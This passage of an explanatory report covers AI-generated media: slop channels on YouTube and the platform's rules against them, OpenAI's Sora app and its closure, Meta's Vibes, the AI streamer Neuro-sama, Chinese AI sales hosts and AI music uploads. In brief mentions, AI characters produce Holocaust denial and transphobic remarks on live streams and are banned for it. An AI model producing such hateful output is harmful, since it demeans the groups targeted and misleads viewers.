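The feed experiment used one account. YouTube chooses each Short partly by how the viewer responded to earlier ones, so a second account might have seen a very different mix. The 500 Shorts were therefore not independent draws, which would have given the AI share to within about four percentage points. Kapwing's headline range of 21% to 33% "of YouTube's feed" also covers only Shorts.

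The 278 channels are small relative to YouTube as a whole. They make up 1.9% of the channels that Kapwing examined. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Shorts averaged more than 200 billion views a day, so the channels' 63 billion lifetime views equal what Shorts gets in about eight hours. Their estimated income is 0.3% of YouTube's $36 billion in advertising revenue in 2024. The true shares must be higher, since the study left out channels that were too small to trend or that mixed AI with other material.

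Lists of popular channels give higher figures. According to *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), four of the ten YouTube channels with the most subscribers in May 2025 used AI material in every video. The ranking must be by new subscribers, because the largest channels overall, such as MrBeast's, are not AI channels. Some of the four showed signs of inflated numbers. The Guardian found that nearly one in ten of the fastest-growing channels that July were AI channels.

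More recent measurements cover particular networks. A Guardian report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *YouTube channels spreading fake, anti-Labour videos viewed 1.2bn times in 2025* (2025) describes more than 150 anonymous channels that used AI scripts to attack the British government. Their 56,000 videos drew almost 1.2 billion views in a year, or about 21,000 each. The average video would earn $43 at $2 per thousand views, and less than $5 at Garilao's rate. The lower sum would be good pay if a video took five minutes to make, but not if it took an hour.

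DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) examines more than two dozen channels that mixed invented events into imitation news reports. The channels used synthetic hosts, duplicated material and synchronised their posts. They had nearly two billion views but fewer than two million subscribers, or about a thousand views per subscriber, which suggests that most viewers came through recommendations.

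The total supply of AI video is much larger. *Measured from the feed* (2026) adds up figures from eight AI video services and gets about 6.2 billion videos a year, of which 3.8 billion come from one product, Grok Imagine. The total includes videos that people generated but never uploaded, so it is little help in estimating YouTube's share.

### What human makers say they lost

Pete Kelly, who runs the channel History Time, told 404 Media that someone with AI can now do in a day what used to take six months. To earn as much per day of work, he would need about 180 times as much income per video. His main objection is that the AI videos are inaccurate. He works from academic journals and books, while the AI videos repeat whatever is already online.

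Jason Koebler, a co-founder of 404 Media, told NPR that mass-produced videos are "crushing" artists and photographers who work without AI, because they divert attention. Radesky makes the same complaint about children's programmes. Both complaints are plausible because viewing time hardly grows, but AI videos could be taking that time from television, older slop or a historian's channel. Testing the complaint would take a study like the one of illustrators on Pixiv, comparing subjects flooded by AI videos to subjects that were not.

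Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports that some people who make their own videos but never show their faces complain about YouTube's response to AI videos. They say the recommendation system now favours hosts on camera. YouTube was also testing a survey that asked viewers to rate videos as AI slop on a five-point scale. Even professional editors disagree about what counts as slop, so viewers may well rate human work as slop too.

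### AI videos for children

In early 2026 the New York Times played videos from popular children's channels, such as CoComelon and Ms Rachel, then scrolled for 15 minutes at a time through the Shorts that YouTube recommended. The investigation covered more than 1,000 videos and appears in full in The Star as *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* (2026). In one version of *Old MacDonald*, a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg. Many of the channels called themselves educational.

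In one Times viewing session, more than 40% of the videos that followed CoComelon's *Wheels on the Bus* appeared to contain AI-generated pictures. Reporters identified these using YouTube's labels, visible errors and an AI detector. The Times picked this session out of several weeks' viewing, so the average was probably lower. On the Brookings panel, Franz cited the 40% figure for videos that follow shows like CoComelon, without saying that it came from a single session.

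Evidence of harm to children is indirect. Radesky cites research that links high-quality educational programmes with better language skills, and low-quality ones with behaviour and sleep problems. These are correlations, and they concern children's media in general. She worries that AI videos hold a toddler's attention with sparkles, explosions and surprise eggs but have no story to follow. Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan who makes AI children's videos full time, told the Times that television and other children's channels also rely heavily on visual effects.

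YouTube requires creators to disclose AI only when a video looks realistic, so an AI cartoon needs no label. In April 2026 Fairplay published an open letter signed by more than 135 organisations as well as individual experts. Fairplay asked YouTube to label all AI content, ban it from the YouTube Kids app and from videos marked as made for children, and stop recommending it to anyone under 18. It also asked for a switch for AI content that parents could use, and an end to investment in AI content for children. Google's AI Futures Fund backs Animaj, an AI studio that makes children's entertainment.

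A YouTube spokesperson told Gioino that YouTube Kids limits AI content to a small set of high-quality channels, and that the company was developing labels for the app. The Times had nevertheless found three hyperrealistic AI videos there, which YouTube removed after the Times asked about them. YouTube also cut off advertising income for all five channels the Times gave as examples. Franz objects that the company acts mainly on channels that get press coverage. She notes that in 2017, after a scandal over disturbing videos that used characters like Elsa and Peppa Pig, it removed 150,000 videos.

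### The rule on inauthentic content

In July 2025 YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content" and called the change minor. The rule covers videos that look as if they were made from a template with little variation, or that anyone could easily replicate at scale. YouTube can stop an entire channel from earning money if it breaks the rule. YouTube says its reviewers can't check every video, so they may focus on a channel's main theme, its most viewed and newest videos, and the videos that make up most of its watch time. In its separate principles for children's content, YouTube counts confusing, plotless videos as low quality and says they are often mass-produced.

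The company clarified the rule again on 16 July 2026. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) lists three kinds of material that can cost a channel its place in the Partner Program:

- generic or template-based videos, including tutorials that repackage what is already widely available;
- off-putting or manipulative videos, such as staged animal rescues, with or without AI;
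- AI-generated personas that discuss health, finance or law.

AI video itself remains eligible. Matt Halprin, who heads trust and safety at YouTube, said that the same tools can produce either more good videos or "content farming". In a January 2026 letter, Mohan made managing "AI slop" a priority for the year, but Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026) reports that he also promised to support good AI content.

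### Removals in 2026

That same month Kapwing rechecked its list of the 100 most-subscribed AI slop channels and found that 16 were gone or empty. Together, the 16 had 35 million subscribers, 4.7 billion views and, by the same Social Blade method, estimated earnings of $9.8 million a year. Constantin writes that YouTube terminated all 16, but Net Influencer reports that 11 had been deleted and the other five still existed without any videos, so their owners may have removed the videos themselves.

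New channels kept appearing. In August, *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (Stan, 2026) described channels that drew huge audiences with invented stories about the collapse of Democratic-run states. In early September, the news site Semafor named a network of "ghost creators" who used AI heavily to make cheap, provocative political videos for advertising income. *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (Tani and Massara, 2026) reported that YouTube acted against the named accounts within days. *«يوتيوب» تشن حملة ضد «صنّاع المحتوى الوهميين» وتغلق 20 قناة* (Emarat Al Youm, 2026) reported that YouTube closed 20 channels.

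Franz accuses YouTube of waiting for press coverage before it acts. The September case and the five children's channels both fit this accusation, but it may be unfair, because removals that no journalist prompted rarely make the news.

YouTube now also detects and labels AI videos automatically when their makers don't disclose the use of AI, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos*. But viewers can't use those labels to filter their feeds. In mid-November, *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (Oisin, 2026) suggested only partial remedies, such as limiting time on Shorts. Pinterest already lets users choose how much AI content they see.

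### Does YouTube want less of it?

YouTube takes a share of a video's advertising revenue whether a person or AI made it, and it also supplies tools for making AI videos. Li and Banks point out that Google built its video model Veo 3 into Shorts while paying creators who post slop. *Measured from the feed* estimates that Veo generates about 660 million videos a year in Flow, Google's video-making app. Koebler thinks the platforms tolerate today's slop because they expect that within a few years most online content will be AI-generated and people will want it.

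Advertisers give YouTube a reason to limit low-quality AI videos. The Desk's *YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos* (2026) connects the July rules to YouTube's competition with television for advertising budgets, since brands care about what their advertisements appear beside. Halprin said that viewers who find a video off-putting may not return to the channel, "or maybe even the platform". If slop brings in well under 1% of advertising revenue, as Kapwing's figures suggest, it would make little sense for YouTube to risk the rest for it.

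YouTube's preferred penalty, expelling channels from its Partner Program, is also the one that costs it the least. Since late 2020, its terms have allowed it to run advertisements on channels outside the program and keep all the revenue. Expelling a bulk channel therefore takes away its owner's reason to upload, while YouTube can keep earning from the videos that remain. Removing videos or recommending them less reduces views on YouTube.

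Creative Bloq's opinion piece *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop* contrasts YouTube's advertising business with the subscription pools of the music services. A subscriber pays the same whether people or AI made the songs, so a music service gains little from AI tracks.

YouTube said on 4 December that it was excluding fully AI-generated tracks from subscription payouts so that more of the money reaches human artists (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*). It will have to decide how much human work a track needs to avoid counting as "fully AI".

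## Sora and Vibes: feeds made only of AI video

On YouTube, AI videos appear among human-made ones, so people see them without looking for them. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched Sora, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched Vibes. Both feeds showed only AI video and depended on people choosing to go there to watch it.

### Ten-second clips with your own face in them

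The Sora app ran on Sora 2, a video model that generated speech and sound effects along with the picture. A user typed a description and got a ten-second clip a few minutes later. Users could also start from a photo, but not one with people in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). To appear in a clip, they first recorded a short video of themselves, which the app used to verify who they were and copy their face and voice. They could then put themselves into any scene and let friends put them into videos too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, let other users put him in their videos.

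The clips went into a vertical feed like TikTok's, where other users could remix them. OpenAI said in its launch statement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), that it had designed the app "to maximize creation, not consumption". The feed favoured people the user already followed and clips likely to inspire new ones. OpenAI had no plan to sell advertising, and its only plan for making money was to charge for extra videos when demand exceeded its computing capacity.

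Meta put Vibes in its Meta AI chatbot app. Dorn (2025), in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, describes opening the app in October 2025 and finding an endless feed of videos, including a breakdancing mouse in a blue suit, a tidal wave, a waving cat, and Jesus handing out fish. The mouse video had 1,000 likes and 12 comments, most of which made no sense.

### Downloads and daily users

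Sora launched on 30 September 2025, on iPhones only, by invitation, and at first just in the United States and Canada. It still reached a million downloads within five days, faster than ChatGPT had. The analytics firm Appfigures estimates monthly downloads, but two reports based on its data disagree. The first column of the table below (in millions) comes from Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*. The other two come from Broderick and Bumas's *OpenAI's Sora 2 started off scorching hot. Things have slowed down since*, which includes launch day in its October figure.

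| Month | All phones | iPhone | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5 | 2.7 | not yet released |
| November 2025 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| December 2025 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| January 2026 | 1.2 | – | – |

Neowin's figures show that downloads fell by about a third in December. The other count shows almost no drop that month and a collapse in January. Ubergizmo (2026) reports about 1.1 million downloads in February.

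Sora's November peak in downloads overstates how well the app was doing. The Android version came out on 4 November and supplied 1.4 million of that month's downloads, while iPhone downloads were already falling, even though OpenAI had dropped the invitation requirement in its main market and opened the app to more countries. TikTok was downloaded more than 18 million times in December, although most people who wanted it must already have had it.

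Sora's download count is evidence only of curiosity. The traffic analytics firm Similarweb estimated that the app had about a million daily users soon after launch and 750,000 in December. The number later fell below 500,000, according to *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT*, a Wall Street Journal report (Jin and Toonkel, 2026). Fast Company Middle East cites an estimate of slightly more than a million weekly users in early 2026, when ChatGPT had about 900 million. People had downloaded the app almost ten million times by the end of January, so it had about one daily user for every twenty downloads. In early December, the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that users spent an average of 13 minutes a day on Sora, compared with 90 on TikTok.

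### What a clip cost, and what it could have earned

The owner of a bulk YouTube channel pays to make each video and has some reason to stop when the videos don't make money. Sora's users could make about five clips a day for free. OpenAI bore the cost and earned nothing from views.

Jin and Toonkel's source said that Sora lost roughly $1 million a day. *Why Sora failed* (Asplund, 2026) puts the figure at $15 million a day, at about $1.30 for each ten-second clip. At that price, $15 million would pay for 11.5 million clips a day, which is more than eleven per daily user even at the app's peak and over twice the free allowance. The lower estimate is far more believable, because $1 million would pay for about 770,000 clips, or between one and two per daily user. At $1 million a day, Sora would have lost about $175 million over the 25 weeks from its launch to the closure announcement.

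Ubergizmo puts the app's lifetime income from in-app purchases at $2.1 million, while PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI's Juvenile Culture* (2026) puts OpenAI's income from Sora at $1.4 million. The difference is about the size of the 30% commission that app stores usually take. Both figures understate the income, because most of it came from subscribers to ChatGPT's paid plans, which included longer or better videos.

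Advertising would not have closed the gap. In 13 minutes a person can watch at most 78 ten-second clips. If the average user also made one clip a day, the average clip would get no more than 78 views in the app. At $2 per thousand views, the rate Kapwing assumed for YouTube's slop channels, those views would earn 16 cents, an eighth of the clip's estimated cost. At the kitten channel's rate, they would earn less than 2 cents. A YouTube video can cover its cost because thousands or millions of people watch it, whereas an app that encourages everyone to make videos spreads viewing time over many more of them.

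### The Disney agreement

Disney and OpenAI announced a three-year agreement on 11 December 2025 that would let Sora's users make short videos drawing on more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars, along with their costumes, vehicles and settings. The licence covered animated, masked and creature characters, such as Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader, but no actors' faces or voices. Disney would show a selection of the clips on its streaming service, Disney+. It would also use OpenAI's models in its own products and give ChatGPT to its employees.

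Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a set price. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the deal involved no cash licence fee and was entirely in warrants, so OpenAI would have paid for the characters with rights to its own shares. The deal still depended on the companies negotiating final contracts and getting their boards' approval.

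Disney saw the agreement as proof that AI companies would license characters instead of copying them. It had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter the day before. In February Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, told investors that Sora clips would soon appear on Disney+. Disney also expected to start using a business version of Sora in the spring, for work ranging from marketing to special effects.

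On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced it was closing Sora. Many Disney executives had learned of the decision less than an hour earlier. TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* mentions reports that teams from the two companies had met about a joint project and heard the news half an hour later. The investment never went through and no money changed hands, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. Jin and Toonkel wrote that Disney was by then discussing other AI tools with more than a dozen possible partners.

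### Why users left, and why OpenAI closed the app

The app shut on 26 April, and OpenAI set 24 September as the closing date for the developer version. It also dropped plans to put video generation into ChatGPT and cancelled training of its next video model.

OpenAI said it closed Sora because it was short of computing power. It was about to finish a new language model, code-named Spud, and wanted chips for the coding and business products that would run on it. Anthropic was ahead in the market for those products, and OpenAI was preparing to go public. Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator* quotes Altman saying that he loved Sora, "but we need to concentrate our compute and our product capacity" on automated researchers and companies.

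This account explains the timing convincingly, but OpenAI would probably not have closed a popular app over cost alone. A million dollars a day is $365 million a year, or about 1.5% of the $25 billion in annualised revenue that Asplund's firm estimated for OpenAI that February. The loss was hard to justify because fewer people were using the app each month.

Part of the decline was novelty wearing off. Broderick and Bumas, who study online trends, describe a recurring pattern with AI products, in which curiosity gives way to boredom and mainly devotees and trolls remain. The fall in iPhone downloads after the first month and the short visits both fit this pattern. Sora also had the same problem as any new social network. Its most distinctive feature was making videos with friends, but it had a million daily users at best, so most people's friends were not there.

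Disputes over copyright and likeness probably mattered less. Early on, users filled the feed with deepfakes of celebrities and dead public figures. They could make Martin Luther King Jr. announce a dream about a new season of the video game Fortnite, until his estate complained and OpenAI blocked videos of him. Campaign Asia's *OpenAI shuts down Sora, billion-dollar Disney deal comes to an end* reports that CODA, a Japanese trade group whose members include Studio Ghibli, demanded that OpenAI stop training on its members' work. The talent agency CAA objected that rights holders had to opt out. Tighter rules may have removed some of what people came for, but the app kept losing users after Disney, one of the most protective rights holders, agreed to license its characters. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, reports that critics complained that closing the app does nothing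 for people already harmed by deepfakes.

The larger problem was that people could watch Sora videos without using Sora. Users could easily post their clips to TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, and OpenAI seems to have counted on the free publicity. BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets* says that clips flooded those apps while Sora was still closed to most people. Accounts that only reposted them drew millions of views. OpenAI's rivals kept the audience and any advertising income.

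Interest in Sora clips also faded on YouTube and Instagram. In the first half of December, only 20 YouTube videos tagged as Sora's reached a million views, though each of them had more views than Sora had daily users. One popular reposting account on Instagram had stopped uploading after a few weeks. Counting tagged videos misses some clips, because people who repost them often leave off the tag. Other companies' video models were also catching up. By the time of the closure, OpenAI's best video model ranked 19th on one leaderboard, behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. A fall in Sora clips is therefore weak evidence of how much AI video people were watching.

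### Vibes, and AI video in ordinary feeds

Pixel Envy's *OpenAI to Discontinue Sora App, Video Platform* noted that Vibes was still running when OpenAI announced Sora's closure. The number of people who use Vibes is unknown. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on 29 July, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that Instagram had reached 2 billion daily users and Threads, Meta's text-based network, 500 million monthly users. Neither he nor the finance chief, Susan Li, mentioned Vibes. The omission doesn't prove that Vibes failed, but companies usually mention growing products on investor calls.

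Zuckerberg planned to put AI video into the feeds people already use. He said that Facebook and Instagram draw on posts from friends and from creators the user doesn't follow, and that Meta's new image and video models would add "a whole new and nearly infinite universe of personalized content". On the same call, Li said Meta was using AI to reduce the share of low-quality content its systems recommend. Whether Meta can do both depends on how good the generated videos are and whether it counts dull videos as low quality when people keep watching them.

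Meta is still launching separate apps for AI creations. In July it released Pocket, where users describe a small game or interactive toy, AI writes the code, and the result goes into a social feed. Meta calls these creations "gizmos" (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta's new app is basically social media for vibe-coded games and experiences*). Zuckerberg told investors that he expected new apps to become much easier to release, so such experiments may cost Meta little.

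AI video has large advantages in an ordinary feed over a separate one. Viewers don't need to install another app or bring their friends to it, and advertisers already pay for the space around the clips. A viewer who scrolls past a generated clip may see someone's holiday video next and stay. On Sora the next clip was also generated, so anyone tired of AI video had to leave.

Despite more publicity than almost any new app gets, Sora drew only about a million people a day at its peak. That is strong evidence that few people want an app just for AI video, at least for ten-second clips by strangers and friends, but much weaker evidence about demand for AI video in general. People open Hongguo, the Chinese microdrama app, for its stories, many of them AI-made, and FUNTASTIC YT's viewers came to watch a kitten. A feed whose only distinction is that all its videos are AI-generated gives viewers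 little reason to leave TikTok, where they can watch AI videos too.

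## AI streamers and never-ending shows

Hardly anyone paid for Sora's clips, but fans of the AI character Neuro-sama bought more than 140,000 subscriptions to its Twitch channel in five days in December 2025. A subscription on Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming site, starts at $4.99 a month, and the streamer usually keeps about half. Neuro-sama is a VTuber, a streamer who appears as an animated figure. More than 20,000 VTubers were active by the end of 2022, and nearly all of them were people who spoke and moved for their figures, but Neuro-sama has no human performer.

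### How the character works

Vedal, a pseudonymous British programmer, began in 2018 with a program that played the rhythm game *osu!*. On 19 December 2022 he relaunched it with a voice, an animated figure and the ability to talk to viewers. A language model writes replies to the chat, a speech program reads them in a high-pitched voice, and captions appear beside the figure. Separate systems handle movement and gameplay (Adler 2026, *AI-Generated Streamer Neuro-sama Becomes Twitch’s Most-Subscribed Channel*). Vedal has declined to say how the language model works. When the model produces something forbidden, the voice says "filtered" instead.

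AI generates only the speech and gameplay. The illustrator Anny designed the character, and human songwriters and producers made the two five-song records released in November 2026.

Vedal also performs, as a small turtle that sometimes sits on Neuro-sama's head, and the character insults him. Tubefilter's *It's happening* (2026) quotes a fan who describes his job as making Neuro-sama "better at trolling him nonstop". After one memory upgrade, it called him a mosquito for weeks. He also had to remove a metal-pipe sound effect because it played the sound constantly. Maintenance is part of the show too, since in "developer streams" he fixes the code live, plans the schedule and takes requests for changes. Human streamers come on as guests.

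He also decides when each stream ends. The early broadcasts ran for nine hours, but he cut them to two or three because he thought longer ones bored and overwhelmed viewers. Neuro-sama streams continuously only during one event a year, although Adler describes the stream as continuous, as did a rival streamer on air.

### The January 2026 record

A subathon is a broadcast that viewers prolong by paying. Each new subscription typically adds time or brings a promised stunt closer, so fans who already subscribe have a reason to buy more, which they can do by giving subscriptions to other people in the chat, often in bulk. Twitch encourages bursts of buying with the Hype Train, a counter that climbs through levels as long as purchases keep coming.

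Vedal's third subathon began on 19 December 2025. The channel's subscriptions rose from about 7,500 beforehand to over 151,000 about five days later, according to Spilled.gg's *Vedal987 hits 162,000 active Twitch subscriptions and becomes the platform’s most-subscribed channel*. By 2 January 2026 it had more than 162,000, while Jynxzi, the leading human streamer at the time, had about 74,000.

About 158,000 of the 162,000 subscriptions were gifts, and viewers had taken out roughly 4,500 for themselves. One enthusiast can buy hundreds of gift subscriptions, so the total is a poor guide to the number of fans.

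The count later rose past 162,000. A Hype Train on 5 January added about 126,000 subscriptions, and The Daily Dot's *An AI-powered VTuber has become the top Twitch streamer* gave a count of 296,482. The count peaked at 343,215 before the subathon ended on 10 January, according to the tracking site TwitchTracker. That was the third-highest figure in Twitch's history, but less than a third of the 1.1 million that the American streamer Kai Cenat reached in a subathon in September 2025. Reports that an AI had become the most-subscribed streamer were therefore correct for that week, but it did not set the all-time record.

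Gifted subscriptions expire after a month unless someone renews them. Tubefilter's *Have you heard?* (2026) reported that Jynxzi was back on top by 30 January. Murko's *Twitch subs leaderboard* (2026) ranked Vedal's channel fourth on 6 February, with 32,343 subscriptions, some of which may have been January gifts about to expire. The apparent fall of 91% is only approximate, because Murko's figures come from a different tracker, which misses some automatic renewals.

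By May, Neuro-sama's channel was not in the top ten in GrowthScribe's *Who Has the Most Subs on Twitch Right Now?* (2026), where tenth place had 24,759 subscriptions. GrowthScribe is a marketing blog, but its list comes from the usual trackers. Neuro-sama therefore probably has between several thousand and 25,000 subscriptions in a normal month. Cenat's count fell even further, to about 20,000 in May, after he had largely stopped streaming, so a collapse after a subathon is not specific to AI streamers.

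Tubefilter's *An AI VTuber is setting world records on Twitch* estimated that Vedal made almost $212,000 from an earlier record, a Hype Train on 1 January 2025 that brought in 84,904 subscriptions. The estimate assumes a price of $4.99 each, split evenly with Twitch. More than 18,000 of the subscriptions came from a promotion for the video game *Valorant*, which added one gift for every five that viewers bought. By the same method, the 158,000 gifts of the following winter were worth about $394,000 to him, or somewhat less, because Twitch charges lower prices in some countries. Spilled.gg cites running costs of $1,000 to $7,000 a month. At $7,000 a month, the winter's gifts would cover more than four years of computing, though that leaves out the artists and Vedal's own full-time work.

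Neuro-sama's share of viewing is much smaller than these sums suggest. Streams Charts, an analytics firm, counted just under 1.51 million hours watched for the character in the third quarter of 2025, when there was no subathon. Net Influencer reports 462.5 million hours for all VTubers in the same quarter, which makes Neuro-sama's share about 0.3%. If the firm's count leaves out Bilibili, the Chinese site that carries the same broadcasts, the true share would be higher but still small.

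Human VTubers show little sign of having lost their audience to AI streamers. *VTubers set a new cumulative watch time record in Q1 2026* (Dempsey, 2026) reports that people watched VTubers for 571.9 million hours in the first quarter of 2026, and credits much of that record to independent streamers. The most prominent was TheBurntPeanut, a man who appears as a talking peanut.

### What the fans are buying

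The best evidence on why people pay comes from Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM*. They surveyed 334 fans, interviewed 12 and analysed the chat from eight of Neuro-sama's ordinary broadcasts. They compared these broadcasts with 14 by two human VTubers with a similar style, Filian and Camila.

Viewers on Twitch can pay to have a message stand out. Neuro-sama received about 41 paid messages an hour, while the two human streamers received about 12 each. Neuro-sama's busier chat explains part of the gap, but a larger share of its chatters also paid, at 1.59% compared with 1.18% and 0.83% for the humans.

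The messages differed too. Ye and colleagues used an AI model to classify each one, based on the minute of video around it, as an attempt to steer the show or a reaction to it. In Neuro-sama's streams, 85% were attempts to steer, while in the human streams more than half were reactions, such as wishing Filian luck in a tournament. One viewer paid about $5 to ask what Neuro-sama remembered about them, and the stream turned into a game in which the character collected viewers' birthdays. Neuro-sama's fans were paying to influence the show in front of a few thousand other viewers.

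Ye and colleagues also argue that this income is steadier than a human streamer's. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly paid messages were spread across broadcasts. It is 0 if every stream earns the same and close to 1 if a single stream earns everything. Neuro-sama scored 0.24 and the humans 0.35 and 0.41. The result is fragile because it rests on six to eight streams per channel and excludes special events, when most of the money comes in. Of the fans who had paid, 68% said they did so mainly on such occasions, and two Hype Trains supplied some 245,000 of the subscriptions behind the January 2026 peak. Neuro-sama's income may well be steady across ordinary streams, but over a year it is extremely uneven.

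Camila is also an awkward choice because her fans and Neuro-sama's must overlap. She is a regular guest on the channel, and she drove the record Hype Train of 5 January while Vedal was away, partly by promising to commission a new figure for Neuro-sama.

In the survey, 42% of fans had paid something. The researchers recruited largely through fan groups and offered Neuro-sama soft toys as prizes, so the figure applies to devoted fans. About half of the respondents had not regularly watched VTubers before, which is further reason to doubt that Neuro-sama mainly took viewers from human VTubers.

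### Shows with nobody in charge

*Nothing, Forever*, an endless parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, began in the same month as Neuro-sama's relaunch. Its blocky characters spoke lines from a language model around the clock on Twitch. In February 2023 Twitch suspended the show for two weeks after the lead character made transphobic remarks in a stand-up routine. Its makers explained that they had switched to a weaker model when their usual one failed.

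Neuro-sama had served a two-week ban weeks earlier, apparently for remarks that included denying the Holocaust. Vedal strengthened the filters and brought the character back with a song. By early February the channel had nearly 140,000 followers, up from just under 100,000 at the time of the ban. *Nothing, Forever* also returned, but it had no host to turn its return into an event and the joke was already familiar, and it has drawn little attention since. That November a Bloomberg reporter called most attempts at AI entertainment "overhyped flops" but made an exception for Neuro-sama, which still averaged about 5,000 viewers.

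With Showrunner, a service from the start-up Fable, a user types an idea and gets an animated scene or episode set in an existing show. Fable opened it to the public in July 2025 with an investment from Amazon. It was free at first, with a planned price of $10 to $20 a month. It remains unproven whether many people will pay regularly for episodes they prompt themselves. Fans also pay to influence Neuro-sama's streams, but thousands of people see the result at once, while an episode that one person orders has no such audience unless it spreads elsewhere.

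In September 2026 the streamer N3on announced on X that he was doing his "last stream as a human being" and that an AI version of him would run on the streaming site Kick whenever he was offline. He explained the copy by saying, "If I'm not streaming, you guys have something to watch". *N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself* (Ocho, 2026) reports that followers called him a sellout. N3on then said, confusingly, that it was not AI, and that he would keep streaming every day himself. Some of the people who criticized the idea may still have watched.

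### China's AI sales hosts

In China's live shopping broadcasts, hosts demonstrate products that viewers can buy on the spot. Software firms copy a host's face and voice, and the copy reads a sales script and answers questions for as long as the shop likes. MIT Technology Review reported in 2023 that a brand could have a copy made from a few minutes of video for about $1,000. The cost of running one is less clear. *AI-generated videos are already displacing actors and livestreamers across China's entertainment industry* (2026), gen-ai.news' summary of a Financial Times report, says only that AI hosts cost a fraction of what human hosts do.

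The best-known sales figures come from June 2025, when AI copies of Luo Yonghao, a famous entrepreneur and host, and his co-presenter sold goods for more than six hours on a platform run by the search company Baidu. Baidu reported sales of 55 million yuan (about $8 million). It also said that the copies took more orders in several main categories than Luo had in person a month earlier, though his broadcast was about two hours shorter. Baidu supplied both the technology and the platform, so it had an incentive to present the result favorably. Because Luo is famous, the broadcast is also a poor guide to how much an anonymous AI host would sell overnight.

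That anonymous host is probably more typical, and it has a different use. A shop that can't afford a night shift can make some sales during hours when it would otherwise be off the air, and even poor sales will cover the cost if the host is cheap enough. The same reasoning explains why AI history channels on YouTube stream around the clock for people who are asleep.

There is less evidence on displaced hosts than on displaced microdrama actors. gen-ai.news reports that livestreamers face similar pressure and that labour disputes over AI are rising, but it gives no figures for lost jobs or changes in pay. The number of AI hosts wouldn't show how many people lost work, because some may cover night hours when a shop used to close rather than replace someone on the afternoon shift. Measuring displacement would require comparing how many hours shops hired people for before and after adopting the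 software.

### Scarcity, community and a known human

A common explanation of Neuro-sama's success is that viewers value scarce broadcasts, a community and a familiar human behind the character, and that unlimited streaming time adds little. The evidence supports some parts of this explanation better than others.

Vedal's decision to shorten the broadcasts supports the point about scarcity, but the biggest payments come during a subathon, when fans pay for more hours. The subathon itself is scarce, because it happens only once a year. Scarcity doesn't matter for sales hosts and sleep videos, because nobody tunes in for the host.

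The case for community is the strongest. Fans call themselves the Swarm, after the drones Neuro-sama once proposed using to take over the world. Asked what had made them regular viewers, 19% of survey respondents described a special event. One was the birthday of Evil Neuro, Neuro-sama's "twin sister", when viewers felt that Vedal had given her a worse party than her sister's and rallied to her side. TechRadar's *Twitch’s most subscribed streamer is not human* argues that people who gifted subscriptions were joining in an event as much as supporting a streamer, which fits the survey and the fact that the gifts arrived in bursts.

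It is doubtful that an AI streamer needs a known human behind it. Among fans who had paid, 77% said they wanted to support Vedal and his work, and viewers pressed him to appear more often early on. But 81% cited affection for Neuro-sama, and some fans like the character because no performer is behind it. One told Ye and colleagues that the role-play "never breaks character", whereas a human VTuber can slip, fall ill or quit. The 5 January Hype Train also set its record without Vedal, though it needed Camila. People around the character seem to matter, but they need not include its creator. N3on's followers knew him very well and still objected to the copy.

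Microdramas are a clearer counterexample. *Armed into the Song Dynasty* drew billions of views although its makers were unknown, and viewers came back for the story. Its income came from advertising and a very large audience. Gifts are different because the giver usually wants someone to notice them, and a character that answers the giver by name in front of a crowd can provide that.

It is unclear how far anyone could repeat Neuro-sama's success. TechRadar argues that a generic chatbot could not, since the character took years to develop. Ye and colleagues chose to study Neuro-sama because its following was far larger than any other AI VTuber's, but that also makes it a poor basis for generalising. If community and good timing were enough, several AI streamers should have paying audiences of this size by now, but so far only one does.

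## AI-generated songs and the royalty pool

Unlike a gift to Neuro-sama, which someone must choose to pay for, playing one more song on a music service costs a subscriber nothing, so someone who owns enough songs can draw money from the pro rata pool by having computers play them.

AI has made it easy to build a large catalog of songs. Suno and Udio, the best-known song generators, turn a typed description into a finished track with vocals. Distributors, the companies that deliver music to streaming services, will release the track for almost anyone who pays a small fee.

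### Half of Deezer's new music

The best measurements come from Deezer, a streaming service based in Paris, which has run new music through its own AI detector since January 2025. Most of the figures below come from its press statements, chiefly *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), Deezer (2025) for September, and *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) for June. The April 2025 figure comes from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, and the January 2026 figure from Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

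| Month | Fully AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
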